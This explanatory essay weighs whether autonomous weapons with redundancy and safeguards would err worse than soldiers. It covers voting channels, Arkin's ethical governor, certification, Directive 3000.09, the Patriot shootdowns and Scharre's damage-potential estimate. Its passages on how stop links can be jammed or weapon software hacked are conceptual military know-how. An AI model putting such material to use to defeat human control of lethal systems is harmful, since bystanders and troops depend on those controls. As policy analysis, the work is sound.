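# Are machine decisions in war worse than human ones if the machines have redundancy and safeguards?

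## What is being compared, and what "worse" could mean

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles, and cheap drones with image-recognition software have now made more general versions practical. People have long disputed whether such weapons would do more wrong than the soldiers whose decisions they replace. One side argues that engineers can give a weapon backup sensors, cross-checks, limits and a way to stop it, and that people in combat err so often that a machine with these protections need not be worse. Opponents reply that a faulty machine can repeat its error many times before anyone intervenes, that fast weapons on both sides could widen a war without anyone intending it, and that no one may be held responsible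 for the deaths. Others think people and machines should check each other.

Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people comparing different weapons, decisions or kinds of harm.

### Weapons and the human "loop"

The U.S. Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system in nearly the words used above. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the definition, which expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Read literally, such definitions also cover some very old devices. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde points out in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. AI adds the ability to attack a target that nobody picked in advance, in surroundings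 that change.

Military writers describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, works this way in practice. It can find and track a target by itself, but the operator makes the final decision, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person halts it, as the Patriot air-defence system does in its automatic mode. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve an attack nor halt it in time. The Israeli Harpy, a drone dating from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters without human approval.

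These categories describe how people use a weapon as much as how engineers built it. Anduril markets the same Altius as having an operator *on* the loop, since the drone can carry out the whole mission alone. The difference between "on" and "out of" the loop is also a matter of degree. A commander can switch off an automatic sentry gun, but *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on these weapons, places the gun out of the loop, along with the U.S. Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, because no person can monitor and react at the machine's speed. The classification therefore depends mostly on whether a person can intervene "in time", which an operator cannot do if the stop button takes four seconds to reach and the gun fires after two.

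The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also hard to draw. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether the operator or the drones selected those targets.

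Decision-support systems are software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. The best-known example is Israel's use of such software to recommend targets in Gaza. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) distinguishes these systems from weapons that act alone. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make that difference smaller in practice. An officer who approves every proposal within seconds has formal control over the decision but does not catch the software's errors.

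### Three levels of decision

The smallest decision at issue is whether to attack a single target, such as a vehicle, a radar or an incoming missile. The next level is managing a battle, which means deciding which targets to attack, in what order, with which weapons and how fast. Software is moving into this level too. Anduril's Lattice platform coordinates groups of drones that hunt and strike together under a single operator, and the company Scale AI has described "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and execute sequences of actions alongside commanders. The largest decision is whether to use force at all, including whether to use nuclear weapons.

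Erskine and Miller argue that scholars and diplomats have concentrated on the battlefield and neglected this last level. They see two ways AI could affect it. The first is automated self-defence, which could start fighting that no government chose, for example if two states' underwater or aerial drones reacted to each other, or if software responded to a cyberattack. The second is decision support, where leaders still decide but rely on a system's predictions about what an adversary will do. Erskine and Miller expect AI to contribute more directly to such decisions soon, but concede that this is speculative.

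France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep nuclear decisions under human control. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024, and 61 states supported a non-binding document with similar wording that year. These pledges leave the final choice with people, but they don't keep AI out of the intelligence and warnings those people would rely on.

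Evidence from one level of decision-making transfers poorly to another. Missile defence systems can be tried repeatedly against a narrow class of objects, and engineers can usually tell afterwards whether a decision was correct. Decisions to go to war are rare and differ greatly from one another, and historians still argue about which were mistakes. A good record in missile defence is therefore weak support for letting software advise a president on war.

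### Backups, safeguards and failing safe

Redundancy means using more than one component or channel for a task, so that one failure does not decide the outcome. A channel is one complete path from sensor data to a judgment to fire or hold fire. Suppose a drone carries a heat camera and a radar, each feeding its own software. If the drone attacks only when both channels report a tank, one faulty channel cannot cause a wrongful attack on its own, though it can make the drone spare a real tank. If a report from either channel is enough, the drone will miss fewer tanks but hit more things that are not tanks. Whether redundancy protects bystanders or the mission therefore depends on how the designers combine the channels.

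The protection also depends on the channels failing at different times. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several channels or weapons fail together. A good decoy could fool both camera and radar, and a gap in the developer's training examples could make both sets of software fail.

A safeguard is any design feature or procedure that prevents, limits or stops a wrongful engagement. Examples are a boundary on the map, a cap on ammunition, a time limit, a stop command and a lawyer's review before the mission. Some safeguards are fail-safe, meaning that a fault leads to the less dangerous state, usually holding fire. U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) includes such a rule: a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area must break off or seek input from its operator. But holding fire can be the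 more dangerous state, as when a fault stops a ship's guns during a missile attack.

### Four yardsticks

A wrongful engagement is an attack on a person or object that those responsible did not intend to attack or could not lawfully attack. The most obvious way to compare people with machines is by error rate, the number of wrongful engagements per decision. Decisions to hold fire count too, so a crew that looks at a thousand vehicles and attacks ten has made a thousand decisions. But a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer wrongful engagements. If drones are so cheap that an army makes ten times as many decisions, it will carry out five times as many wrongful engagements even if it halves its error rate.

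Another measure is the size of the worst failure, which depends on damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it. A system can make fewer errors than another and still have a larger worst failure. In an invented example, a hundred human crews each judge a hundred vehicles over a month and wrongly attack one. Those 100 wrongful attacks in 10,000 decisions are scattered across the front, and each destroys one vehicle. A hundred drones running identical software then judge the same number of vehicles and make only 40 errors, but all 40 happen within a few minutes, when the drones meet a convoy of buses of a model that the software misclassifies as army trucks. The drones have less than half the crews' error rate, but their worst failure is forty times as large. The crews' commander could also have learned from the first few mistakes and warned the other crews,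 while the drones made their errors too quickly for their commander to intervene.

Escalation, an intended or unintended rise in the scale or severity of a conflict, has to be measured separately because it can happen without any targeting error. For example, an armed robot boat might correctly identify a hostile vessel and lawfully sink it the day before two governments were due to sign a ceasefire.

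Finally, a decision could be worse because it leaves an accountability gap, meaning that no person can fairly or legally be held responsible for the harm. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains accountable, since "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law." *Warfare* notes, however, that blaming the person who switched the weapon on may seem unfair when that person could not have predicted what it did.

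There is no agreed way to weigh these four measures against each other. Two people could agree on every figure in the bus example and still disagree about which force is worse, because one cares about total deaths over the month and the other worries more about a single disastrous afternoon. Hinds raises an objection that none of the four captures, that letting an algorithm determine who lives and dies crosses a moral red line, and says this is "not something that you can fix with better technology." Someone who accepts that will reject the machine even if it beats people on every measure, so evidence about redundancy can settle the question of performance for them but not whether the machine is worse.

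### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test gives people and machines the same task under the same conditions. So far, automatic weapons have been used much of the time in settings that suit them, such as open sea and sky, against objects that move like missiles. Soldiers at a checkpoint have to decide whether a driver who fails to brake is an attacker or is frightened. Comparing the weapons' record with the soldiers' would mostly measure the difference between the two tasks.

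The test should also compare the whole human organisation with the whole machine system. In a well-known 2005 case for robots, which *Warfare* reproduces, Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command said that they do not get hungry, are not afraid and do not forget their orders. This is true, but it compares a machine with one exhausted soldier. Soldiers also have redundancy and safeguards, including rules of engagement, other observers, a radio link to headquarters and the prospect of a court martial. The opposite mistake is to compare a full chain of command with an algorithm alone, including its bugs and openness to hacking. A machine system includes the people who test it, maintain it, choose where to send it and can call it back. The comparison should also account for what an enemy does to deceive the machine system.

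### The position in late 2026

Public evidence about autonomous weapons in combat is thin, and much of it comes from interested parties. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive at. The V2U can reportedly perceive, select and attack a target without an operator. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that autonomous weapons have struck independently in select instances but have not been widely rolled out. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent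 the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) goes further, calling these weapons "already a reality" and saying they are spreading fast, though its definition is broad enough to include older air-defence weapons.

None of these accounts includes a count of decisions or wrongful attacks, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Neither can the heavy toll of drones in general. NPR reported that the UN attributes 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year to drones, but in the same report NPR described people as still controlling such weapons, however remotely. Most of those deaths therefore belong on the human side of the comparison.

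U.S. policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that the policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. Contrary to common belief, it does not require a human in the loop. There is no public report that the U.S. military has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no official statement that it has not.

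American plans now lean towards scale. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In a November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the leaders of Project Agincourt, the team preparing for the command, set deadlines of January 7 for a nominee for commander and October 1, 2027 for a first working capability. The new command needs authorization from Congress, although according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if legislation does not come. The approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly. "Unmanned" also covers remotely piloted drones, so the command's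 name does not prove a plan to take people out of the loop. But the potential for damage grows with large fleets that share software.

International rules have moved more slowly. From November 16 to 21, 2026, states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five years of talks on them. Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and held up the opening day by objecting to the agenda. Israel had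 also signalled reluctance about binding rules.

States reached the compromise before dawn on the Saturday. Løvold (2026) recounts the last night from the pro-treaty side in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. An expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference defended this as a significant step after more than ten years of discussion, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The consensus rule still applies, so the United States or Russia can also block a binding protocol at the end of the two years.

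## The case that well-engineered machines would be no worse

Defenders of autonomous weapons have made their case in engineering proposals, law journals and online essays, and no single text contains all of it. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. People in combat err so often that a machine does not have to be very good to match them.
2. Redundancy can bring a machine's error rate below the human one, even if each of its channels is no better than a person.
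3. Armies can show by testing that a weapon meets this standard before they use it.
4. Safeguards limit the harm from the errors that remain.
5. People can still answer for that harm.

If all five premises are true, a well-engineered weapon compares well with soldiers on error rate, on the size of its worst failure and on accountability. None of them is about escalation, so someone could accept them all and still expect fast weapons to widen wars. The premises also support one another. Redundancy gives a commander little reason for confidence if testing cannot show that it works, and the argument depends more on safeguards when testing can show less.

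### The standard that soldiers set

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees the battlefield accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and acts on his decisions. Heller cites decades of psychological research on how biases, emotions and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially under danger and uncertainty. He concludes that, as sensors and AI improve, it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obey the laws of war better than soldiers ever have.

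Heller also answers the objection that machines cannot feel compassion. Soldiers sometimes spare people out of pity, but he thinks their stress and anger do far more harm in combat than their pity prevents.

Research on soldiers' failings can show that the standard machines must meet is lower than critics assume, but it is not evidence that machines meet it. The claim that it is "a matter of time" before they do is a forecast.

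Heller also denies that an autonomous weapon decides anything. He argues that it carries out targeting rules people gave it, so when it kills, a person has already decided to kill that kind of target. This argument fits the Harpy, the radar-hunting drone, better than it fits a drone with image-recognition software. Engineers can specify which signals count as enemy radar. With image recognition, developers choose the category "army truck", but the software learns from examples what an army truck looks like. It could therefore attack a bus that nobody chose as a target, even though a person chose the category.

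Kyle Bogosian draws on his service in a field artillery unit to defend autonomous weapons in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He writes that soldiers do not deliberate morally about each killing. They memorise rules of engagement, which he calls an algorithm, and infantry often fire at a position rather than at a person. In an artillery strike, an observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew fires at the angle it receives. None of them stops to ask whether the killing is right, so Bogosian thinks replacing them with machines loses less than critics suppose.

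Armies already have redundancy. For example, the fire direction centre can refuse an observer's request, so a machine would have to match the observer and the centre together.

### Three channels and a vote

Suppose a drone has three redundant channels, each of which wrongly reports "fire" for 1 in 100 harmless vehicles and wrongly reports "hold fire" for 1 in 100 real targets.

If the drone attacks when at least two of its three channels agree, it attacks a harmless vehicle only when two or three channels are wrong at once. Exactly two can be wrong in three ways, each with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, and all three are wrong with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01. The total is 0.000298, or about 3 in 10,000. Requiring all three to agree lowers the probability to 1 in a million. But all three channels recognise a real target with a probability of 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97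 percent, so the drone then misses about 3 percent of real targets.

| The drone attacks if | Harmless vehicles attacked | Real targets spared |
|---|---|---|
| its only channel reports "fire" | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| any one of three does | about 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| two of three do | about 3 in 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| all three do | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 100 |

These differences matter most where real targets are rare. Suppose a road carries 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are army trucks and the rest civilian. A drone with one channel attacks 99 of the trucks and 99 civilian vehicles, so half its attacks are wrongful. With a two-of-three vote, it attacks nearly all the trucks and about three civilian vehicles. If all three channels must agree, it attacks 97 trucks and would be expected to attack about one civilian vehicle for every hundred such roads it watches.

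Each channel in this example errs at least as often as the human crews in the earlier bus example, who wrongly attacked 1 vehicle in 100, so the improvement comes entirely from combining channels. But multiplying their error rates is valid only if the channels err independently. Any flaw they share sets a minimum error rate that voting cannot lower.

Designers can also choose which kind of error a machine is more likely to make. A soldier who waits to be sure may be killed, whereas a drone that waits risks only itself and perhaps the mission. Unlike a mistaken attack on a bus, a mistaken decision to spare a truck can be reversed another day. For a cheap drone hunting trucks, it may therefore be reasonable to let 3 percent of targets go in order to achieve a wrongful-attack rate of 1 in a million.

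Requiring all channels to agree before firing does much more harm when the weapon protects people, so machines make restraint easier only where holding fire doesn't leave someone exposed. If a ship's guns followed this rule, about 3 of every 100 incoming missiles would get past them, and sailors would die. The navy would have good reason to let any one channel trigger the guns instead, although that would endanger 3 in every 100 harmless aircraft that came near.

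### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked out how a weapon could apply such restraint. He did the research for the U.S. Army and collected it in the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He called the central component an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The ethical governor sits between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack, and every proposal has to pass through it.

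The governor first compares the proposal with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, such as a ban on attacking hospitals. A single violation stops the attack. If there is none, the governor checks whether the mission orders require an attack on this kind of target in this place. If they don't, the weapon holds fire. Finally, the governor checks proportionality. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and aim point, finds the combination that achieves the objective with the least harm, and blocks the attack if even that harm would be excessive for the military value of the target.

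Arkin's team tested the design in simulation. One scenario was based on a real incident in Afghanistan, in which an American drone crew found Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery and held fire. The simulated drone also held fire, because the cemetery was on the list of protected places.

Arkin added a second component, an "ethical adaptor", that compares the harm each strike caused with the harm predicted. If the harm is greater than predicted, the adaptor restricts the weapons the robot may use for the rest of the mission. This could stop a robot from repeating an error if it can observe the harm and the errors come slowly enough for the adaptor to act between them.

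He expected robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly, and he supported a moratorium on their use until researchers could show that they behaved better.

The governor's main weakness is that it depends on other software to describe the scene. If the image-recognition software labels a bus as an army truck, the bus passes the prohibition check, matches the mission orders and counts as a valuable target. The governor checks for bad plans and unlawful orders, but it adds no independent way to recognise the target, so it cannot produce the improvement in the table above.

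### Certification instead of control

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former U.S. Navy fighter pilot, proposes a way to establish that a weapon is good enough. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she objects to campaigners' demand for "meaningful human control" because nobody agrees on what it means. It could mean that a person launches the weapon from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches until impact with a few seconds to abort. Even someone paying perfect attention takes about half a second to see a problem and react.

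Two disasters illustrate her doubts about human control. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. One government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. In 1999, an American guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates.

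Cummings would replace human control with "meaningful human certification", a two-layer process. First, senior people certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. Manufacturers and the armed forces must then prove, through rigorous tests, that the weapon resists hacking and that it identifies and attacks such targets significantly better than people would in similar circumstances. If a weapon ever met this standard, she thinks armies would be obliged to use it. Heller also prefers certification to control.

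By this standard, Cummings concluded in 2019 that the Tomahawk cruise missile passed, but that weapons that would use machine learning to find moving targets fell far short. The Tomahawk can hit a well-mapped building from more than 1,000 miles away, more accurately than a pilot can. In one experiment she cites, software that could recognize an upright school bus failed when the bus was in an unusual pose, such as on its side. Overturned vehicles are rare in traffic but common in war. Engineers also had no reliable way to predict when such software would fail, which undermines the premise that armies can prove reliability in advance. Image recognition has improved since then, but a weapon that relies on it would still have to pass the comparison with people.

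The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that certifying the weapon alone is not enough. The bombs hit the coordinates the CIA supplied, so a perfect weapon would have hit the same building. Automating the attack does not correct mistakes in choosing the target, and a fair comparison has to count those mistakes against both the human and the machine system.

Cummings also gives a reason to doubt that people will answer for a machine's errors. She notes that the United States indemnifies weapon manufacturers against accidents on the battlefield. Bogosian argues that when soldiers kill innocent people, the blame often falls on the commander who put bad procedures in place, and that for an autonomous weapon it would fall on the engineer or programmer in the same way. But American engineers will not be in the commander's position until that protection is abolished, as Cummings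 wants.

### What each safeguard can contain

Even a unanimous vote is sometimes wrong, so the case for machines also depends on limiting the harm an error can do. The simplest limit is a geographic boundary outside which the weapon cannot attack, so a mistake cannot lead it to strike the next town. This works only if the weapon's navigation is accurate, and an enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation signals. Designers can add a second navigation method that needs no outside signal and have the weapon hold fire if the two methods give conflicting positions.

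A time limit keeps the commander's information from going out of date before the weapon strikes. The tank formation in the earlier example scattered within 20 minutes, and after several hours a column of refugees could have taken its place.

Limits on target type help most when the target is distinctive. Military radars emit signals that buses and tractors don't, so a weapon restricted to radars will encounter few other things it could mistake for a target. A rule against targeting people directly offers limited protection, because the weapon can still attack vehicles and buildings with people inside.

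Capping the number of attacks limits the damage machines can do. If the drones in the bus example had paused after every five attacks until a person had looked at the images, they would have destroyed five buses instead of 40. The drones would need to communicate with one another to do this, but if they could not, the commander could send them out five at a time.

Unlike the voting system and Arkin's governor, these limits still work if the recognition software is completely wrong. A drone that mistakes every bus for an army truck will still stay inside its boundary and stop when its time is up. This is the best reason to think safeguards can contain even failures that nobody predicted.

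Other safeguards depend more on circumstances. A default to hold fire suits a weapon hunting trucks much better than one defending a ship. An abort link lets an operator call off an attack, but an enemy can jam it. The drone can instead be designed to stop attacking unless it receives a fresh signal every few minutes. This protects bystanders if the link is lost, but it also lets the enemy stop the attack by jamming the link. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists jamming, terrain and distance among the causes of drones losing contact with their operators, and treats autonomy as the remedy. The conditions that make armies want autonomy therefore also make an abort link less dependable.

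Self-deactivation disables weapons that outlast their purpose. The 1996 treaty rules on landmines require redundancy for this. At least 90 percent of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The same approach would suit a drone that lands with a live warhead.

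Identification checks mostly protect friendly forces. A weapon can send a coded radio challenge and hold fire if it receives the correct reply. A missing reply is weak evidence that a target is hostile, since a friendly transponder may be broken and a farmer's truck doesn't have one.

Logs can't protect the first victims of a fault, but they let investigators reconstruct the sensor readings and find out who authorised the mission. Engineers can then correct the fault in every weapon that runs the same software, which is faster than retraining thousands of soldiers. A drone that destroys itself in the attack has to transmit its log first, so this safeguard also needs a working link.

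### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, in addition to "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the rule on breaking off attacks that overrun their intended time or area. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the technology. After initial operational testing, the armed forces must test whether further changes have weakened critical safety features.

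Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

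Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit such waivers and make the reviews transparent, and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones. The CSIS researchers want the directive to explicitly cover software that only directs other weapons, because such software may soon select targets and decide when to strike without an operator.

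The directive supports the premises about testing and safeguards, but it does not require a weapon to be as good as a soldier or set a maximum error rate. It does make a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum standards of risk and reliability. Developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which, according to the directive's glossary, does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. A weapon could meet this requirement and still fail Cummings's test.

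Practice may also fall short of the rules. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described a congressional watchdog's findings on Pentagon weapons and other projects that use AI. Officials said these projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines.

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update and called for a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as still pending on July 24, and it is not clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

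The order requires agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Another provision is meant to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system that American forces depend on, which would prevent a manufacturer from keeping its own emergency stop. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth on June 12 to ask what would protect American and allied troops if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. Just Security observed that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because policy restricts them. New wording could remove that safeguard without any change to the hardware.

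### Whether armies would field a worse weapon

Bogosian argues that if armies judge machines competent enough to replace soldiers, the machines will probably be at least as good as soldiers at avoiding errors. His reason is that armies have experience with dangerous equipment and suffer when it fails.

One reply is that armies also care about cost. A commenter under Bogosian's essay pointed out that most of the cost of killing someone with a bullet is labour, which autonomous weapons reduce. According to the CSIS paper, a small attack drone in Ukraine typically needs three to six people. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. To avoid such expense and danger, an army might accept a machine somewhat worse than a soldier at telling trucks from buses. The memo that Vincent obtained lists "winning the cost exchange" as part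 of the approved mission of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command.

Suppose an army can afford either 1,000 drones with three channels and a two-of-three vote, or 3,000 drones with one channel each, and that every drone examines the same number of vehicles. At the error rates above, the larger fleet destroys about three times as many real targets but makes about a hundred times as many wrongful attacks. If the army faces few consequences for those attacks, it has a motive to buy the larger fleet and give up redundancy.

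Competition adds to the pressure. The CSIS researchers write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using fully autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learning from every attack. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they say that nobody has yet fielded complete autonomy on a drone. They propose experimenting in American training exercises, which need not mean sending untested weapons to war. But an army that fears defeat will compare a new weapon with the risk of losing, as well as with how its own soldiers perform.

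Buyers may also resist limits that a supplier wants to keep. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute shows that buyers and sellers can bargain over safeguards, but it is weak evidence that the Pentagon would accept a less accurate weapon, since a government can object to a company's veto for other reasons.

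Armies do suffer consequences for some wrongful attacks. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego warned that the United States could lose its bases and overflight rights if it killed allied troops or local civilians, and that an enemy might deliberately trigger such an incident. Bogosian's argument is therefore strongest for friendly fire and for operations that depend on a host country's goodwill. It is much weaker for civilians on enemy territory, whose deaths may have very little effect on the attacking army.

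Even if machines target better than soldiers, they could increase harm by making war more frequent. Bogosian accepts that governments might fight more readily if they risked machines instead of soldiers. Using an estimate that half of war deaths are civilian, he calculated that robots would increase total deaths only if governments valued the difference between losing soldiers and losing machines at more than a third of the total cost of war. He thinks robots could either increase or reduce total deaths, and that an increase is more likely in foreign interventions than in wars of national defence. He adds that remotely controlled weapons would have the same effect.

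Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they would make war easier to start. He rejects nearly every other objection but thinks critics understate this one, since weapons that spared more civilians would also make leaders more willing to go to war. He replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. That is a good reason not to single out autonomous weapons, but they could still add to the number of wars.

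## The case that machines would be worse even with safeguards

Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) that an autonomous weapon could be more dangerous than the same weapon waiting for a person's approval, even if it made fewer mistakes. He is concerned with how much harm the weapon does on the rare occasion when it fails. He assumes that it works lawfully under most conditions, and he leaves morality and responsibility aside.

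Scharre compares two automated weapons that differ only in whether a person approves each attack. If he is right, armies have a reason to keep a person in that role, but it does not follow that soldiers with rifles would do better than machines.

### How much harm a weapon does before someone stops it

Damage potential depends first on the hazard of the task. A drone with 2,000-pound bombs can do more harm with one mistake than a drone with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars. The next factor is how fast the weapon attacks. The last is how long people take to stop it, which includes noticing the fault, working out what is wrong and getting a command through. Multiplying the three gives a rough upper limit:

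damage potential = harm per wrongful attack × attacks per minute × minutes until someone halts the weapon

Suppose a gun fires at a new target every five seconds and its crew needs a minute to halt it. If a fault makes it treat every object as hostile, it could wrongly attack up to 12 targets before the crew stops it, or fewer if it runs out of ammunition or things to shoot at. If the gun needed approval before each shot, the operator might approve one, see what it hit and refuse the next, though an operator who couldn't see what the first shot hit might approve the second just as readily.

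The formula also shows that some protections make a fault less likely, while others limit the number of attacks it causes. A two-of-three vote makes the fault less likely, but if all the channels are wrong, the gun still fires 12 times. A cap can reduce that to five, and a crew that can halt the gun in ten seconds reduces it to two. An answer to Scharre therefore has to rely more on caps, time limits and stop commands than on redundancy.

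Scharre illustrates the point with four weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar. Even if its software would mistake a civilian transmitter for a target, the missile can hit the transmitter only if it is in the missile's narrow field of view at the right moment, and the crew can then decline to fire another. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across something it misidentifies. Each Harpy can destroy only one object, but its operators may be unable to recall others already in the air.

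The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One requires a person to approve each target, so its operator can stop after the first bad shot. The other attacks on its own and could continue until it ran out of missiles, perhaps after 8 to 24 hours in the air. All four weapons could have the same error rate for each radar they examine.

### The Patriot shootdowns

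Scharre's most detailed evidence from a real weapon is the record of the Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 24, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radars. The system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves also failed, and the operator approved the shot, which killed the jet's crew.

American forces then kept their Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On April 2, another battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack. But the battery was in automatic mode, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten, so it fired at once. Its missile hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

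These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, or 18 percent. Its error rate per decision was far lower. Sixty batteries were deployed while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking each friendly aircraft it observed would shoot down hundreds.

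Scharre concludes that people failed to prevent the two shootdowns but did stop them from becoming a long series. The failure to prevent them is well supported, and it is evidence against the view that a human approval button is enough. Whether people prevented more shootdowns is harder to establish, because nobody has observed what a Patriot without human supervision would have done. Some evidence suggests the Tornado error would have recurred. The day after that shootdown, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked onto his aircraft, and Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. But Scharre thinks the cause of the F/A-18 shootdown was so rare that it probably would not have happened again.

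Crews who work beside a weapon, as on a ship or base, can also disable it by hand, but a distant drone can be stopped only through its software and radio link. With a single hack of that software, an enemy could both start wrongful attacks and block the stop command meant as a safeguard against them.

### A thousand weapons with the same flaw

A software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon. Scharre therefore wants armies to consider how much damage all the weapons of one type operating at the same time could do, which an average error rate does not measure.

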